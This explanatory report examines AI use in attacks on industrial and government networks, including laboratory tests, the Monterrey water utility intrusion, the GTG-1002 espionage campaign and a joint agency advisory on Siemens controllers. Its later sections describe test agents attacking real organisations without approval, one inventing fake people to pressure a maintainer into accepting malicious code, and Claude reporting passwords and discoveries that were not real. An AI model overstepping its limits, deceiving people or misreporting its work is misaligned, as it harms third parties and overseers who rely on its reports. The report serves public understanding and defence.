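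Public reports of attacks on power companies and heat plants leave out much more than a criminal's own manual does. A capable AI might be able to fill in some of those gaps, particularly for common equipment. But a report on one plant doesn't describe how another is wired. And an exact copy of the 2016 attack on Kyiv would include the coding mistake that made part of it fail.

### How the tests compare

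| Test | Target | What the models started with | Defences | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Real equipment in a laboratory factory | Network address ranges and general directions | Firewalls, separate zones and security software | Approved every exploit and physical action | A simple chosen physical effect |
| Forescout | One real controller | A working exploit for a similar controller, and the device's software | No active defenders | Guided the model throughout | Access, then accidental destruction of the controller |
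| Frenos | A simulation | The target, existing access, available actions and goal | No security team described | Supplied the facts | A plan that worked in simulation |
| PNNL and Anthropic | A model of a water plant | A written description of the attack, and ready-made tools | Protections under test, which people could improve between attacks | Described the attack and wrote some of the tools | A rebuilt attack; physical effect not reported |

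Booz Allen's test is the strongest evidence because its models started with the least information and still moved real equipment. Mythos Preview also had to find its own way from ordinary computers to industrial systems to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated range. Together, the two results strongly suggest that AI hacking skill extends beyond office networks.

The tests also weaken a common reason to expect physical attacks to stay rare. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers have been unable to recognise which equipment matters. Booz Allen's models could do this at least some of the time, as with the relay and the SCADA gateway. A model that can pick out the important devices in minutes would save an attacker much of the reconnaissance that took months in Ukraine.

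Recognising a device is easier than predicting what a whole process will do. A robotic arm moves as soon as it receives a command, and its controller reports its position. Someone who wanted the wrong dose of chlorine to reach a town would also have to know how the water flows, how long it stays in the tank and what the stand-alone chlorine meter will do. In the four tests, no model is reported to have caused this kind of harm in a process it had to work out for itself.

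None of them reported testing a model against plant staff who were trying to stop the attack as it happened. In Ukraine and Poland, staff limited the damage by switching to manual operation or reloading their controllers. Given the 16 minutes Booz Allen reported, staff might not have time to prevent an attack's first effect. They could still restore service afterwards, and Booz Allen recommends keeping tested backups of controller programs and practising how to restore them.

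The scores will probably soon be out of date. By December, two of OpenAI's models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened office network, so the first stage of an attack like Booz Allen's may already be easier. Zero Energy had no industrial equipment, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. That could matter a great deal for infrastructure. Forescout's researcher got a model past an obstacle it had failed to clear alone, and a criminal with some industrial experience might do the same.

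### Who ran the tests

Most of these organisations have something to sell. In *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, Booz Allen advertises a monitoring service for industrial sites. It had earlier released a report on AI attackers together with a product that lures them towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company said its countermeasures cut the success of such attackers by more than 95 percent in its own tests. Frenos and Forescout are security companies. Anthropic sells access to the model that PNNL used, and the PNNL researchers have discussed commercialising ALOHA.

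A commercial interest doesn't make a result false, and companies like these have the equipment and experience that such tests require. Forescout reported that a controller was destroyed and admitted that its researcher might have done better alone, neither of which helps it sell protection against AI. Booz Allen, however, chose both the factory and the objectives that its models met there. Another company might have used stronger passwords or chosen a goal the models couldn't reach.

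Booz Allen and Frenos also withheld the names of their models. This may make it slightly harder for criminals to choose the best one, but it prevents others from repeating the tests with the same models or checking whether newer versions do better. Forescout named its models and controllers and reported its costs, so another laboratory could repeat that study with the same equipment, a skilled researcher and several hundred dollars' worth of tokens.

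## What happened when AI was used against real networks

Since 2025, several groups of criminals and spies have used AI models to help attack real networks. The designer of a laboratory test chooses its passwords and goals, but these groups had to attack networks as they found them. Investigators have tried to establish how much of each attack the model carried out and how much depended on people.

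### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into a series of Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, the company that uncovered the campaign, counted at least nine victims and 195 million stolen citizen records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Dragos, which helped Gambit with the industrial side, counts 11 government organisations and a water utility in its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Two of the reported victims, the tax authority and the electoral institute, dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

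The utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion from more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial systems, but it found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office and hosts a web page for monitoring and controlling the equipment. Claude identified what the server was for, rated it a valuable target and found that the login page required only a password.

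Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems or learned anything about how the utility's equipment was running. The intrusion therefore achieved only the first of the four outcomes, access, and only to the office network.

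The attack on the controls seems to have failed because the password wasn't on Claude's lists, and probably also because the attacker had come for data and had little reason to keep trying. A more capable AI might have found the password in an engineer's saved files, or found a flaw in the login page. If it had got in, it might have seen labelled control screens like the ones hackers reached in Muleshoe, but it is unclear how much of the utility's equipment it could then have operated.

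The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, so Claude supplied the expertise needed to recognise the server. Dragos says Claude recognised it within hours of gaining access to the office network, much sooner than a person working manually usually would. At other utilities, an AI assistant could show a thief a route to the pumps that the thief would otherwise have missed while taking the billing records.

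Claude wrote a 17,000-line hacking program with 49 modules, all based on publicly available methods, and kept improving it as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos concludes that AI compressed days or weeks of work into hours but added no new ability to attack industrial equipment.

### How much the Mexican attacker still had to do

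The attacker gave directions throughout, even though Claude typed most of the commands. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* reports Gambit's figures of more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,300 commands that AI ran on the victims' systems, over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 30 prompts per session.

It is less clear what OpenAI's models contributed. Claims Journal (2026) reports that when Claude ran into problems, the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI said its tools had refused. But Gambit found that the attacker sent stolen server data to OpenAI's models and received 2,597 reports on 305 servers. Both accounts could be right if the models refused requests for help with an attack but summarised the stolen data.

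### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

A better-known case had become public a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, but some press coverage wrongly reported 30 breaches.

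If "a handful" means four or five, the group succeeded against about 15 percent of its targets. We can't infer much from that rate about what to expect now, because the models that solved the Zero Energy range a year later were far better at hacking. Anthropic describes only espionage, and no attempt to interfere with a chemical plant's machinery.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords, and had the final say on what data to take.

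| Stage | Claude's work | The operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes, to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes, to review the results and choose what to take |

If a stage takes Claude two hours and needs six minutes of a person's attention, one operator could in principle oversee 20 intrusions at once. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated more modestly in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

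The 80 to 90 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because it measures how much of the work AI did, not how difficult that work was. If we count prompts and commands equally, AI did about 84 percent of the work in the Mexican campaign (5,300 ÷ 6,300), even though a person steered it about 30 times a session. The 80 to 90 percent figure also leaves out the software that handed tasks to copies of Claude and tracked the results. People built that software, and Klein called it the hardest part of the system.

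Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It would be a bigger obstacle in a plant, where a claim about a valve is harder to check than a password.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

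Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for in their own networks, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

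In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, since they were likely to be caught. She suggested they may have wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available and the group accepted the risk.

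These criticisms weaken the 80 to 90 percent estimate more than the claim that the campaign took place. The Mexican case also makes Anthropic's general account more credible, because Gambit and Dragos worked from the attacker's own files and found a similar arrangement, in which a person gave directions and Claude did most of the technical work.

### Speed, numbers and new flaws

In both campaigns, AI mostly gave the attackers speed and let a few people do the work of many. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) mentions a third case, in which Amazon found that a small group had used widely available AI tools to help break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries. Speed and saved labor again led to access, and a collective superintelligence would have this sort of advantage on a far larger scale.

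There is less evidence from real attacks that AI finds vulnerabilities people would have missed. The Mexican attacker's 20 exploits all used vulnerabilities that were already publicly catalogued. But this may be changing. Larsen, a Google threat researcher, reports in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit that his team believes AI helped to develop. The best models found so many new flaws in 2026 tests that criminals will very probably find more too.

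### Models that attacked real targets during tests

People approved each major step in GTG-1002, but in the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real targets without anyone's approval. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations. AISI and the testing company Irregular then reported their own incidents. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents were all trying to solve an assigned challenge.

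AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detail about how often this happened. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (about 21 percent) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 percent). These rates aren't very reliable, because some runs affected later ones: one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

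In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. Its staff noticed the incident three days after the activity began and contained it within about an hour.

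Havex's operators had used a similar route, through equipment vendors' software. An AI that got malicious code into a component used by a PLC vendor might reach many plants without attacking any of them directly. But this agent could not convince one careful maintainer.

In Irregular's case, a configuration mistake gave OpenAI's models internet access during a test. The models exploited a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and at one point found and used login details for it.

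The incidents at AISI and Irregular are better evidence than GTG-1002 of what models can do unaided, because the models chose these targets and planned the attacks themselves. They show that at least some real systems are weak enough for a model to break into alone. They don't show how well a model would do against a well-defended utility, because the models attacked whatever seemed useful for their task. Neither AISI nor OpenAI describes an attempt on industrial equipment.

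We also can't tell how often a model would behave like this elsewhere. AISI isn't sure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made an agent think it had to exceed the limits set for it to solve the task, but agents in other runs exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

| Case | Who chose the target | People's part during the attack | What limited it |
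|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey utility | The attacker chose the utility; Claude singled out the industrial server | Frequent instructions | Password guesses failed, and the attacker moved on |
| GTG-1002 | The operators | Approval at a few main decisions, and checking of results | Most intrusions weren't confirmed as successful; Anthropic banned the accounts |
| AISI's tests | The agents | None; staff hadn't sanctioned the actions | A maintainer refused the code, and staff ended the runs |
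| Irregular's test | The models | None; staff hadn't meant to allow internet access | The models exploited the site; Irregular later added safeguards |

GTG-1002's operators may have kept approving steps because they didn't trust Claude's results, or because they wanted to control a sensitive operation. Better models could remove the first reason. A government that cared about the consequences would still want control, but an AI pursuing its own goals wouldn't need anyone's approval.

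### Has AI disrupted an industrial system?

The clearest warning about AI and industrial equipment is a joint advisory that five US agencies issued on 19 August 2026 (NSA, 2026). In the advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), they say that attackers are using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are exposed to the internet, and disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Their targets include controllers used in safety systems.

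The scripts can read a controller's memory and write to it. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later, but they don't name the attackers or report that any plant has been disrupted. Even during a test, though, a mistake like the one that destroyed Forescout's controller could stop a pump at a working plant.

Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, discusses this warning together with the July lockouts at US water systems, but those attacks hit Rockwell controllers, and the advisory doesn't link the two. Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together* compares the Siemens advisory with the one about Iranian-affiliated hackers and finds confirmed effects only in the Iranian case. The official evidence of AI use therefore comes from a different campaign than the official evidence of disruption.

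The closest AI has come to causing a disruption may have been an accident. In August 2026, Gambit described three unrelated attackers who used AI, one of whom had broken into an Australian utility. Claude made a mistake there while trying to change firewall settings, and Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes the result as a firewall outage. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026) also mentions accidental network outages caused by configuration changes. A utility can lose a firewall without its customers losing water or power, so this isn't evidence that AI stopped an industrial process. But it makes Paul Nakasone's worry that an AI agent could cause an unwanted outage more realistic.

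Dragos said in May 2026 that it had not seen autonomous AI attacks disrupt industrial systems, and that some public discussion had exaggerated the danger. The August advisory doesn't report any such attacks either. Both statements were published before GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so they describe what attackers did with weaker models.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of what the public knows about AI attacks depends on who was able to notice them. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the group used Claude, and the company acknowledges it can't see how people use other models. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

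Suppose attackers carry out 100 AI-assisted intrusions. In 40 they use commercial models, and the developers notice half of these. In the other 60 they use private copies, and investigators recognise AI in 5 percent of these. The public would learn of 20 cases with commercial models and three with private ones. Commercial models would account for 87 percent of known cases but only 40 percent of all cases.

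Victims usually have even less evidence of AI use than developers do, since a stolen password works the same way whether a person or a program enters it. In a report quoted by The Stack, the security company Volexity said that no single piece of evidence can prove an attacker used a language model. But it was highly confident that one group had, partly because of the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and partly because the group made "nonsensical decisions". CERT Polska suspected AI use in one of the Polish wipers for a similar reason.

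Investigators who rely on such signs will mostly catch AI that works badly. A better model would make fewer strange mistakes, so attackers could use AI more while victims recognised it less often. In the Mexican case, according to Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, researchers learned what AI had done only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. If the attacker had protected those servers, the intrusions might have looked like the work of a fast, well-organised human team.

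No AI-driven disruption has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a water operator who finds a stopped pump can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the command that stopped it. No large, lasting outage is known to have been caused by AI either, and this is stronger evidence, because people would notice such an outage and investigators would have good reason to look for its cause.
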